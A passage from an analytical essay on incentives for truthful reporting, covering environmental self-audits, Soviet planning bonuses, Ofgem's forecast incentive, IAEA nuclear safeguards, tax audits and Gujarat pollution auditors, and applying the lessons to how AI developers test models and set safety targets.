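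The regulator could instead discount the fine when a firm discloses a harm. A firm can't show the regulator a harm it hasn't found, so a verified disclosure proves that it investigated. But verification is difficult. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a firm might disclose its milder violations to draw attention away from the worst ones, or make up a moderate problem without investigating at all.

The last proposal is "inverse negligence", an extra fine for any harm that the firm would have chosen to fix if it had known about it. Unlike criminal enforcement, which usually punishes knowledge, this fine punishes ignorance. To apply it, the regulator has to know what the repair would have cost.

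By 2000, 21 American states had taken a different approach by giving some legal protection to the findings of firms' internal audits. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, which Innes later wrote with a co-author, compared states between 1989 and 2003. It found that keeping audit findings privileged tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity from penalties increased it. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since broad immunity also removes the reason to prevent violations.

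### How hard to test a model

A developer faces the same choice when it decides how thoroughly to test a model. It could ask the model a few hundred dangerous questions and record that the model refused to answer. Or it could give specialists several weeks, good tools and unlimited attempts to draw out the most dangerous behaviour they can. The thorough test is more likely to find a dangerous capability. It also leaves logs, internal messages and employees who know the result, and a bad result may require expensive safeguards under the company's safety framework. A developer that runs only the weaker test can truthfully write that it found no evidence of a dangerous capability.

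Basing the consequences on effort looks more practical here than it does for factories. A recipient can ask how many attempts the testers made, with which tools and for how long, and can have an external evaluator repeat some of the work. But a developer could pad those figures with thousands of easy tests. A regulator that judged by the mode of detection would be more lenient about a danger that came to light through the developer's own test logs than about one that outsiders found after release. Under a disclosure discount, a developer might publicise a modest weakness to look candid, a risk Pfaff and Sanchirico describe. Inverse negligence would penalise a developer for missing a flaw that competent testing would have found and that the developer would have fixed.

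All these schemes need an estimate of how testing affects the odds of detection. An environmental agency can estimate this from thousands of facilities. Only about a dozen AI companies have even published a safety framework, so anyone setting such penalties soon would have to guess.

### Voluntary disclosure under the Clean Air Act

The best evidence on whether organisations respond to these incentives comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its Audit Policy, which began in 1995, offers lower penalties to firms that disclose and correct their own violations. A firm that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and fixes it within 60 days can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine, though it may still have to pay back whatever it gained by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

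Toffel and Short (2007) report in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* that their earlier research found facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled out their industry for attention. Kaplow and Shavell's condition implies this, because these facilities had more reason to fear detection, and a higher p raises the expected penalty for staying silent.

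However, the firms mostly confessed to paperwork failures. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined 137 cases under the policy, covering about 3,400 violations. Failures of reporting or record-keeping made up 91.5% of these violations, compared with 17.0% of those that the EPA found through its standard enforcement. In one batch of 600 violations that the agency publicised, 511 were a telephone company's failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines proposed before any discount were also lower than in ordinary cases, which suggests that the violations were minor. The policy's exclusion of serious harm must account for some of this pattern, and internal auditors may be good at finding missing paperwork. But the same pattern would also appear if firms disclosed small violations and kept quiet about large ones.

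Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that hadn't. Matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two preceding years. Toffel and Short compared how the two groups changed from two years before the disclosure to five years after it. To measure environmental performance, they counted abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank.

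| Change relative to matched facilities | All disclosers | Clean recent record | Recent citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No detectable change |
| Abnormal toxic releases per year | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, not statistically significant |

The EPA had never promised to inspect disclosers less often, but in practice regulators did so for facilities with clean records. For those facilities, disclosure had a beneficial side effect, so D, as defined above, was negative. Facilities with a recent citation did not get fewer inspections for disclosing, and they showed no clear improvement either.

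Compliance also seemed to improve. In the 2007 version of the study, inspections in the five years after a disclosure were more than twice as likely to find no violations as inspections of the matched group. Toffel and Short were careful about this figure because an inspector who thinks well of a firm may overlook violations. The count of toxic releases doesn't depend on inspectors, but the facilities report it themselves. Many of the disclosed violations were failures to report emissions, so better reporting should have raised the count, and the fall is therefore fairly reassuring. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the published version, concluded that the lighter enforcement seemed warranted.

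The matching can't rule out that a new manager had already decided to clean up and that this decision led to the disclosure. A regulator can still use disclosures to choose whom to inspect, because they are informative either way. But the uncertainty matters a lot if the regulator hopes that a disclosure programme will make bad firms improve, and the figures for facilities with recent citations aren't encouraging.

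### Pressure at Anthropic

Most self-reports to the EPA concerned paperwork violations. An AI developer that declares its model dangerous may have far more to lose. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has described what this is like from inside, in an account published in his own name rather than the company's.

The earlier policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research, and tied each one to safeguards. Karnofsky thought the safeguards for the higher thresholds could not be achieved in the time available. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of those thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down while its competitors carried on. He expected this to damage the company severely and do the public little discernible good,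 so he felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had actually made unreasonable calls.

That last statement is also a self-report, from someone who took part in the work. Karnofsky also had a reason to mention the pressure, since it was one of his arguments for dropping the implied commitment to pause. But it is an unflattering thing for an employee to admit, so the pressure is easier to believe than the assurance that nobody gave in to it. Assessors could also have given in without lying. By his account, a company can spend a long time unable to show either that a risk is low or that it is high, and an assessor in that position may lean slightly towards the convenient answer without noticing.

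Anthropic has at least once reported a conclusion that was inconvenient for it. In May 2025 it switched on stricter protections after concluding that its argument that the risk was low had become too weak. The protections took a lot of work, but the company could build them, so the admission was much less disruptive than one that required a pause.

Karnofsky argues that honesty will be easier under the new policy because Risk Reports only have to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. Anthropic has reduced D in the inequality by removing the consequence that outsiders may have cared about most. The company could now say frankly in a future report that a model is dangerous without being obliged to stop.

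## Why stated plans are set too low or too high

A factory that emitted 80 tonnes last year can report that figure or lie. Its manager has more freedom in setting a target for next year, because no true figure exists yet. The manager chooses the target knowing what the recipient will do with it. That gives the manager reason to set an easy target if a regulator will judge the factory against it, or to promise more than the factory will probably deliver if it needs a permit or is competing for a grant.

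Fines for misreporting do little to discourage easy targets, because setting an easy target is not misreporting. A manager who expects to cut emissions by 10% and commits to "at least 2%" is sincere and will very likely keep the commitment, but the regulator learns almost nothing from it about next year's emissions.

Soviet factory managers earned bonuses for meeting production targets, so they tried to convince their superiors that they could produce very little. Paying for output alone would have removed this temptation, but the planners needed to know in advance what each factory would make. If a steelworks delivers less than expected, the factories that depend on it may have to stop, and unexpected extra steel is of little use to them. In 1971 the planners began letting enterprises choose their own targets and made the bonus depend on the choice. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman,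 1976) works out which target a manager would choose.

### The Soviet bonus formula

The scheme has three stages:

1. The planners give the enterprise a tentative target ȳ and a tentative bonus B̄ for meeting it. They also announce three rates, α, β and γ.
2. The enterprise chooses its own target ŷ, which can be higher or lower. Its planned bonus becomes B̂ = B̄ + β(ŷ − ȳ).
3. The enterprise produces an amount y. If y is at least ŷ, it receives B̂ + α(y − ŷ). If y falls short, it receives B̂ − γ(ŷ − y).

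The bonus rises at rate β with the stated target. It also rises at rate α for output above the target and falls at rate γ for output below it. The scheme works only if 0 < α < β < γ. The Soviet instructions set γ at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below β.

Suppose α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 4, in roubles per tonne, and the planners offer 100 roubles for a tentative target of 80 tonnes. A manager who knows that her factory can make exactly 100 tonnes earns the most by setting her target at 100, which gets her 140 roubles. If she says 90, she gets 130, because the last ten tonnes earn 1 rouble each instead of 2. If she says 110, she gets 120.

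Managers are rarely certain, though. Consider what happens when an uncertain manager raises her target by one tonne. Her planned bonus goes up by β. If output then meets the higher target, she has given up the α she would have earned on that tonne as a surplus, so she gains β − α. If output falls short, the extra tonne of shortfall costs her γ, so she loses γ − β. She does best to keep raising the target until the two balance. Writing P for the probability that she meets it,

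P(β − α) = (1 − P)(γ − β)

which gives

P = (γ − β)/(γ − α)

With the rates above, P is (4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or 2/3. The manager names the output that she thinks she has a two-thirds chance of reaching, which is the 33rd percentile of her beliefs, not the mean. If she thinks every output between 70 and 130 tonnes is equally likely, she will name 90 tonnes, although she expects 100 on average. Another manager who expects 100, but thinks every output between 95 and 105 is equally likely, will name just over 98. A planner who took these targets as expected outputs would wrongly conclude that the second factory was more productive.

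The planners can change which percentile the manager names by changing the rates. With γ = 3 she names the median, which equals the mean only if her beliefs are symmetrical. With γ = 10 she names the output she thinks she has an 8/9 chance of reaching, about 77 tonnes. So a regulator that punishes missed commitments harshly should expect low ones. A manager who dislikes risk will name an even lower figure.

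That isn't necessarily a mistake by the regulator. Weitzman argued that the planners should set β in proportion to the value of a tonne promised in advance, α to the value of an unexpected extra tonne, and γ to the harm from an unexpected shortage. If a shortage would stop a dozen other factories, the planners should want a cautious target. Weitzman saw no sign that the planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

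Suppose the manager can make up a shortfall by working harder, and she minds the extra work as much as losing 3 roubles a tonne. She would rather do that than lose 4, so she always reaches her target, and she sets the target as if γ were 3. In the example she now names 100 tonnes. A result close to the plan may therefore show that she worked to hit the number rather than that she forecast well.

The same algebra explains both biases described at the start. If β is lower than α, every increase in the target costs the manager money, so she names the lowest figure the planners will accept. The older Soviet bonuses worked this way, since a higher target brought no extra reward. If β is higher than γ, every increase earns her money, so she promises as much as anyone will believe. Grant applicants are often in this position, because the funder pays for the promise and may do very little when the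 results disappoint.

Weitzman thought the reform looked clever but wanted to see how it worked before judging it. There were already reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding the procedure, and that planners were unsure how strictly to apply the formula when something unforeseen happened.

### When a good year makes the next one harder

The analysis so far assumes that the manager thinks only about the current plan. If she produces 120 tonnes this year, her superiors may conclude that 120 is what she can do. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. An enterprise must then weigh this year's reward against a higher target next year, and may hold back, which is known as the ratchet effect. The 1971 reform weakened this effect because planners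 were supposed to fix the numbers for a whole five-year plan in advance, but a good record could still lead to higher targets in the next plan.

CCU, the largest drinks producer in Chile, shows how strong a ratchet can be. It sets each salesperson's monthly goal by a formula everyone knows: 25% of last month's sales, 15% of the month before, 10% of the month before that, and 50% of the same month a year earlier. If a salesperson sells 100 extra crates in March, her goal rises by 25 crates in April, 15 in May, 10 in June and 50 the following March. Over the year, her goals rise by a total of 100 crates, the same number of extra crates she sold. About half her pay depends on how her sales compare with her goals.

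Until August 2016, supervisors in some of CCU's sales units set goals at their own discretion, and some raised goals after good months much more than others did. The company then moved all these salespeople onto the formula, which weakened the ratchet for some and strengthened it for others. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, found that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. They estimated that removing it entirely would raise sales by 34–39%, but treated this as an upper bound, since no firm can credibly promise never to look at past sales. They also found that daily sales slowed as people approached their monthly goal, and were 27% lower once they had passed 120% of it. I would discount the 27% figure somewhat, because commission stops rising at 125% of the goal anyway.

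The ratchet effect isn't always this strong. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment without labour market competition, and almost none when they added competition, presumably because a worker who can leave has less to fear from a demanding employer. *The Ratchet Effect*, which draws on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that senior managers' targets rose after good results but that this didn't undermine their incentives. CCU faces little competition for its workers, and a company dealing with a national regulator usually has even fewer alternatives than they do.

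One remedy is for the planner to promise not to exploit what it learns. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models what happens when it can't make that promise. In the model, a firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers a bonus in the first year, sees how much the firm produces, and then sets a new bonus for the second. If first-year output reveals that the firm is efficient, the planner sets second-year terms that leave it no surplus. An efficient firm can avoid this by producing as little as an inefficient one in the first year. It will do so if it gives up less in the first year than it keeps in the second, for example if it gives up $100,000 now to keep $150,000 later (in present value).

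The planner in this model is always better off if it can commit to a rule in advance. But a planner that designs the rules can usually change them, and its successor may not feel bound by them.

*Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyses the case in which the planner does bind itself. Freixas and colleagues summarise the result: a scheme that revises targets is generally better than one with fixed targets, despite the ratchet effect. The likely reason is that a fixed target ignores everything the firm could reveal, so it will be too easy for some firms and impossible for others. On this analysis, a regulator can keep learning from reports if it announces beforehand how it will use them and then does so. Designing such a rule is hard even inside one company. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), Holmstrom recalled that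 his own early attempt to improve the incentives around investment planning failed, and that he made all the mistakes a beginner is likely to make.

### Ofgem's Information Quality Incentive

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used a formula related to the Soviet one for more than a decade. The companies that own local electricity networks are monopolies, so Ofgem decides in advance how much each may spend over several years. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference. This encourages companies to save money, but also to forecast high costs, because a higher spending target is easier to meet.

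The Information Quality Incentive, or IQI, dates from 2004 and was supposed to make an honest forecast the most profitable one. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which heard an appeal about it in 2015, set out the mechanism in detail in the CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited*. Let Ofgem's own estimate of a company's efficient costs be 100. The company's forecast then affects its income in three ways:

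- **The allowance** is an average of Ofgem's estimate, with a weight of 75%, and the company's forecast, with a weight of 25%. A forecast of 130 produces an allowance of 107.5.
- **The company's share** of any underspend or overspend falls as its forecast rises, from 60% at a forecast of 100 to 45% at 130.
- **An upfront payment** rewards low forecasts and penalises high ones. It is +1.7 at a forecast of 100 and −3.9 at 130.

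Without the upfront payment, a company that expected to spend 100 would do well to forecast 130, because it would keep 45% of an underspend of 7.5, or about 3.4. The upfront penalty more than wipes this out. These are some of the payoffs from the table Ofgem used in 2014, in millions of pounds for every £100 million of costs in its own estimate:

| Company actually spends | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
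|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | **1.7** | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | **−4.1** | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | **−9.3** | −9.6 |

In each row the best payoff, in bold, goes to the company that forecast its spending correctly. Unlike in the Soviet scheme, the payoff for any given forecast falls in a straight line as spending rises, so a company that doesn't mind risk does best to forecast the mean of its beliefs about its spending. That is probably what most regulators think they are getting when they ask for a forecast.

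But the rewards for accuracy were small. A company that spent 100 lost only 0.2 by forecasting 110 instead of 100. Accuracy made even less difference in the table for gas distribution. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gives the example of a gas company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million. It would have earned £12.1 million, only £0.3 million less than if its forecast had been exact.

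Ofgem derived its estimate partly by comparing the companies' plans, whereas the payoff table assumed that the estimate stayed at 100 whatever they forecast. Companies whose first plans did not win early approval had to submit new ones, in which they cut proposed spending by £743 million. They told the CMA that these cuts had lowered Ofgem's estimate by £625 million. So a company that revealed it could manage on less helped lower the estimate Ofgem would judge it against. This is the ratchet again, within a single round of planning, although each company supplied only part of the evidence.

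Early approval, known as fast-tracking, could instead push forecasts too low. A fast-tracked company received an upfront reward of 2.5% of its spending. Under the original IQI design, a company with an equally efficient plan that missed early approval for some other reason would have received nothing. The companies argued that this gap could tempt a company to underbid.

The appeal was about a change that Ofgem made to the payoff table after the companies had filed their plans. Ofgem had cut its estimates to allow for savings from smart grids and a different view of input prices, which would have left none of the companies still in the process with an upfront reward. It then relaxed the table, at a cost to customers of about £290 million. British Gas objected that this could not improve plans already written and would lead companies to expect lenient treatment in future. Ofgem answered that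 companies would have had less reason to forecast well next time if its late change to the estimates had left them without rewards.

The CMA pointed out that adding the same sum to every payoff doesn't change which forecast is best. An unexpected change can still damage the regulator's credibility, which the incentive depends on. The CMA accepted that Ofgem was entitled to make some adjustment, but partly upheld the appeal. According to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*, the decision reduced the companies' revenue by around £105 million.

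By 2018 Ofgem could compare companies' forecasts with several years of spending. The forecasts had been systematically higher than the costs the companies now expected, by more than 20% in some cases. Ofgem conceded that some of the gap could reflect real efficiencies. Any such scheme is hard to judge by its results, because a company that forecast honestly and then found savings shows the same gap as one that padded its forecast. But penalties were as small as £0.3 million, so padding is a plausible explanation for much of the gap.

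Utility Week reported that Ofgem planned to remove both fast-tracking and the IQI from the next round of price controls, saying that the IQI had failed. As one replacement, Ofgem had considered in 2018 letting a company keep more of its savings where Ofgem could estimate the costs independently. The reward would then depend less on the company's forecast and more on how well Ofgem could check it. If Ofgem could independently estimate £600 million of a £1 billion plan, and let the company keep 50% of the savings on that part and none on the rest, the company's overall share would be 30%. For electricity distribution, Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Sector Methodology Decision* (2020) adopted a "confidence-dependent" rate, which appears to follow the same idea, and a separate incentive for good business plans.

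Ofgem was still addressing this problem in 2024, when its *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* included a chapter headed "Truth Telling and Efficiency Incentives". According to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*, Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending that companies requested in that round, compared with 84% in the previous one. Rewards and penalties for the quality of companies' plans came to at most about 0.12 percentage points of return on equity. Either companies still ask for too much, or Ofgem still cuts reasonable requests.

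### Safety targets that developers write for themselves

Rewards can encourage honest plans only if the recipient can measure the outcome, the reward depends on both the plan and the outcome, and the person reporting has some assurance that the recipient won't later use the report against them. An AI developer's safety targets only partly meet these conditions.

Outsiders can check some outcomes, such as whether a developer met its commitment to publish a report by 1 June or fix severe flaws within 30 days. A target for how well a model resists attacks is harder to use, because the result depends on which attacks the testers try. OpenAI's figure for Astra, for example, came from its own tests. A Soviet manager could not change the size of a tonne, but a developer that had to reach 99% could do so by choosing weaker attacks instead of improving the model.

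No regulator pays developers a bonus for ambitious safety targets, so most of the rates have to come from reputation. A developer gets some praise for announcing a bold goal (β) and probably very little for exceeding one (α). Missing one brings criticism and, if the law makes the goal binding, perhaps a fine (γ). If the penalty for missing a goal is smaller than the benefit of the praise, developers should be expected to overpromise. As the penalties grow, the formula implies that developers will promise more cautiously or look for ways to make their promises less binding. The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments, which lowers γ and should leave the company freer to aim high. A Soviet planner could read a target as the output a manager had a two-thirds chance of reaching, but nobody outside Anthropic knows its rates, so a reader of the roadmap can't tell whether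 a goal is nearly certain or a long shot.

A recipient could ask the developer to attach a probability to each goal. If the developer gave 80% for twenty goals, it should meet about sixteen. Meeting significantly fewer would suggest overconfidence or salesmanship, and meeting all twenty would suggest that the goals were easier than the developer had let on. Asking would take almost no effort, but it would take years to collect enough goals from any one company.

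The assurance about later use looks like the weakest condition. Developers' own frameworks have already shaped laws in California and Europe, so a developer has good reason to think that an ambitious promise could later become a legal minimum. A company well ahead of its rivals might welcome that, because the same rule would cost them more. Other companies have a reason to promise only what they already do. Soviet planners tried to reassure managers by fixing the rates for five years, but a regulator could hardly freeze its AI rules for that long.

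It could make a narrower promise to base each developer's next requirement on what the other developers achieved. A good result would then never raise the requirement for the developer that reported it. This would work only if the results were comparable, so developers could no longer each design their own tests.

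## Whether a report is correct and whether it is complete

Fines for lying and rewards for accurate forecasts work only if the recipient can find out what happened. A factory that must report the emissions from each of its four chimneys could mislead the regulator by giving a false reading for one chimney, or by giving true readings for three and leaving out the fourth. The first report is incorrect because it contains something false, and the second is incomplete because it omits something required. An AI developer's model report would also be incomplete if every score in it were accurate but it left out a required test that went badly.

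An inspector can test whether a factory's report on its chimneys is correct by picking an entry and measuring that chimney. To test whether the report is complete, she has to start on the factory roof and look for each chimney in the report. If she only checks chimneys listed in the report, she will never find one that it omits, no matter how many readings she repeats.

### How inspectors check a nuclear account

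The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned this distinction from bad experience. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and they let the agency check that their uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. These checks are called safeguards. Each state reports how much material it has and where, and its plants keep accounts of the material, much as a warehouse does of its stock.

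At intervals, usually about a year apart, a plant's staff take stock and compare what they find with what the books imply. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock that the staff measure at the end. Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 200 kg, adds 800 kg and ships out 790 kg. By its books, it should have 210 kg. If the staff find 204 kg, the MUF is 6 kg.

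At a reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, inspectors can't expect zero, because every measurement has some error. For plutonium extraction, the IAEA expects an uncertainty with a standard deviation of about 1%. That is 8 kg for the 800 kg that passed through this plant, so a gap of 6 kg is unremarkable. But 8 kg is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount a state might need to make a nuclear explosive. At a plant ten times as large, the same 1% would equal ten significant quantities.

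A state could exploit this by removing a little at a time. Adding up the gaps over several periods makes that harder. Suppose the plant takes stock every month, each balance has a standard deviation of 3 kg, and somebody removes 2 kg a month. One month's loss is well within the normal error. After a year the total loss is 24 kg, but if the monthly errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only 3 × √12, or about 10.4 kg. The gap is then 2.3 standard deviations, which is hard to dismiss. But a badly calibrated scale would also produce a gap that grows every month. Partly for this reason, inspectors give the plant's staff samples of known composition to measure and check the results.

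The entries may also be false. An operator who wants to hide missing plutonium can overstate the plant's shipments or waste, understate its receipts, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. Inspectors therefore compare the plant's accounts with its operating records and with the state's reports to the IAEA. This is reconciliation, which means comparing a report with another record of the same activity and explaining the differences. The IAEA also matches shipments with receipts. If one plant records sending 100 kg and the other measures 95 kg on arrival, somebody has to explain the 5 kg difference. If the second plant has no record of the delivery, the agency has found a missing entry.

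Inspectors also make their own measurements, usually on a random sample. Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each supposed to contain 2 kg of plutonium, and the operator has emptied four of them to obtain 8 kg. An inspector who checks 30 containers at random has a 77% chance of picking at least one empty one. To reach 90%, she has to check 44. The operator might instead take 80 grams from every container. Every container would then be short by only 4%, and she would need an instrument precise enough to detect that. A sensible inspection plan combines quick checks on many containers with precise measurements on a few.

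Repeating all this at every visit would be very expensive, so inspectors use seals and cameras to keep an old measurement valid. A seal should make it impossible to open and close a container without leaving a trace, though it doesn't prevent anyone from opening it. Some reactors now run for 18 months without refuelling. If the core of such a reactor has been under seal, inspectors can do a yearly check without looking at the fuel inside, and count it when the operator next opens the core. Cameras record movements in storage areas between visits. Seals and cameras also help against one of the concealment methods on the IAEA's list, in which a plant borrows material from another plant during an inspection.

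### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. The IAEA inspected its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, visiting mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these areas occupied little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but nobody had given the agency hard information. In an oral history from the American laboratory PNNL, a participant recalls that guards escorted the inspectors to only two or three facilities, and that earth banks 30 to 40 metres high hid the rest. Iraq had built the banks to protect against air attack.

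After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a secret weapons programme. According to a later IAEA article, much of the work had gone on in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself.

The agency could not have found these buildings with the balance equation, because uranium that a state never declares does not enter PB, X, Y or PE, and omitting it creates no discrepancy. The agency could have visited the declared reactors every week, with perfect instruments, and found the account in order each time.

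Safeguards agreements had always covered all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use. When governments negotiated the model text around 1970, they rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a state reported. But for twenty years the agency concentrated on declared material at declared plants, and judged each plant separately. In 1993 it began a programme to check whether states' reports were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which states give inspectors more information and access to more places.

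The IAEA now works out every technically plausible way in which a state could obtain material for a weapon, and looks for signs of each. If it finds none, and the state has accepted the Additional Protocol, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. When checking whether an account balances, an inspector can put a standard deviation on 6 kg of missing plutonium. It is much harder to quantify the uncertainty in a finding that a state has no secret laboratory, and that finding depends on how thorough the search was. The agency claims to offer credible but not absolute assurance.

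Checking correctness can still help with completeness, because a party that leaves something out has to make everything else fit. In 1992 and 1993 the agency's findings in North Korea did not match the country's first declaration, which raised doubts about its completeness. The agency asked to see two more sites, but North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council. The figures inspectors could check were inconsistent enough to justify looking further, even though they had not seen any hidden plutonium.

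### What inspectors can do with plans

States also report plans to the IAEA. Until 1992, a state had to provide preliminary design information for a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, when the building might be nearly finished. Since then the agency has asked for it as soon as the state decides to build the plant or authorises construction, whichever is earlier. This makes concealment riskier, because a satellite picture of an undeclared construction site is now evidence of a breach, whereas under the old rule the state could answer that the report wasn't due yet.

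Early drawings give inspectors something to check long before there is any material to weigh. Inspectors can decide where they will need to take measurements and mount cameras while the design is still cheap to change. They can also visit during construction to compare the building with the drawings and ask about any pipe or room whose purpose is not clear from them.

The Additional Protocol also requires a state to describe its general plans for developing its nuclear industry over the next ten years, once its authorities have approved them. Inspectors can't confirm that a state will build a reactor in eight years, but they can check whether the plan is consistent with everything else the state has declared. If a state plans no uranium enrichment but is buying centrifuge parts, either the plan is incomplete or the parts have another use. Like the advance declarations under the Chemical Weapons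 Convention, the plan also helps inspectors notice when something they expected never appears. It doesn't help them find a secret plant, which a state would leave out of both its plans and its accounts.

### Income that someone else reports

Nuclear inspections don't provide much evidence on how often people would lie without them, since nobody assigns countries to inspection at random. Tax authorities, however, can audit people at random. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax office thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

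In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds report most income directly to the tax office, which enters it on the tax return before the taxpayer sees the form. Other income, such as the profits of a self-employed builder, reaches the tax office only if the taxpayer declares it. Auditors found that people evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that third parties had reported, and on around 40% of the income that only the taxpayer could report. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income.

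The letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported. This is what we would expect from Kaplow and Shavell's condition for truthful reporting. A taxpayer who omits a salary that the employer has already reported is almost certain to get caught, so a threatening letter hardly changes the odds. But a builder who omits a cash payment has a good chance of getting away with it, and a letter makes getting caught seem more likely.

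Evasion in Denmark is much higher for one type of income than for another. Danes' reputed honesty may explain some of their compliance, but it can't easily explain this difference. The 40% figure is probably too low, because an auditor may never find cash that nobody recorded.

Third-party records are especially useful because they reveal missing entries as well as false ones. The tax office can learn of a taxpayer's second job from the second employer's report, without having suspected it beforehand. But the third party needs its own reasons to tell the truth. An employer normally wants to record wages because it can deduct them from its profits. If it pays a worker in cash and neither of them reports the payment, their records will agree but both will be incomplete.

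### Who pays the auditor

Many regulators that can't measure everything themselves rely on private auditors, and often let the audited company choose and pay the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit an audit report every year. An auditor is supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution in the plant's air and water, and send the results to the state regulator.

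In practice this worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were presumably inventing some of their readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a scheme with four changes:

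- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are known as back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

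Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old arrangement. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, were 73% of the auditors' readings and 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors who wanted to please a client seem to have picked a figure that was legal but not so good that it would attract attention.

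Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings, and the new arrangement reduced this by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator was known to disconnect the electricity of serious violators, so the dirtiest plants had a good reason to clean up once the regulator could believe the reports.

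The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. They probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher pay and kept inventing readings, and plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor if back-checks had been the only change. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped. A regulator that wants the same result would be wise to adopt all four changes.

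False reporting continued under the new arrangement. Auditors put 39% of the particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year. In the first year, 70% of plants in the new scheme submitted one, against 74% of the others. In the second year, it was 70% against 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the plants that didn't submit one had closed or claimed that the rule didn't apply to them, so they weren't all hiding something. The reform made reports more correct but didn't noticeably make the regulator's files more complete, which isn't surprising, since engineers can only back-check submitted readings.

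### When everyone knows the inspection date

The plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming under both arrangements. Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could therefore switch on its pollution controls just for that day, and an honest auditor would record a true but unrepresentative figure. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found a way to measure how much this kind of behaviour matters in the United States.

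The EPA limits fine particles in the air. A county that exceeds the limit faces stricter permits for its factories and may lose federal money for roads. Many particle monitors run only one day in six because each sample needs manual work. The EPA publishes the calendar of sampling days a year in advance.

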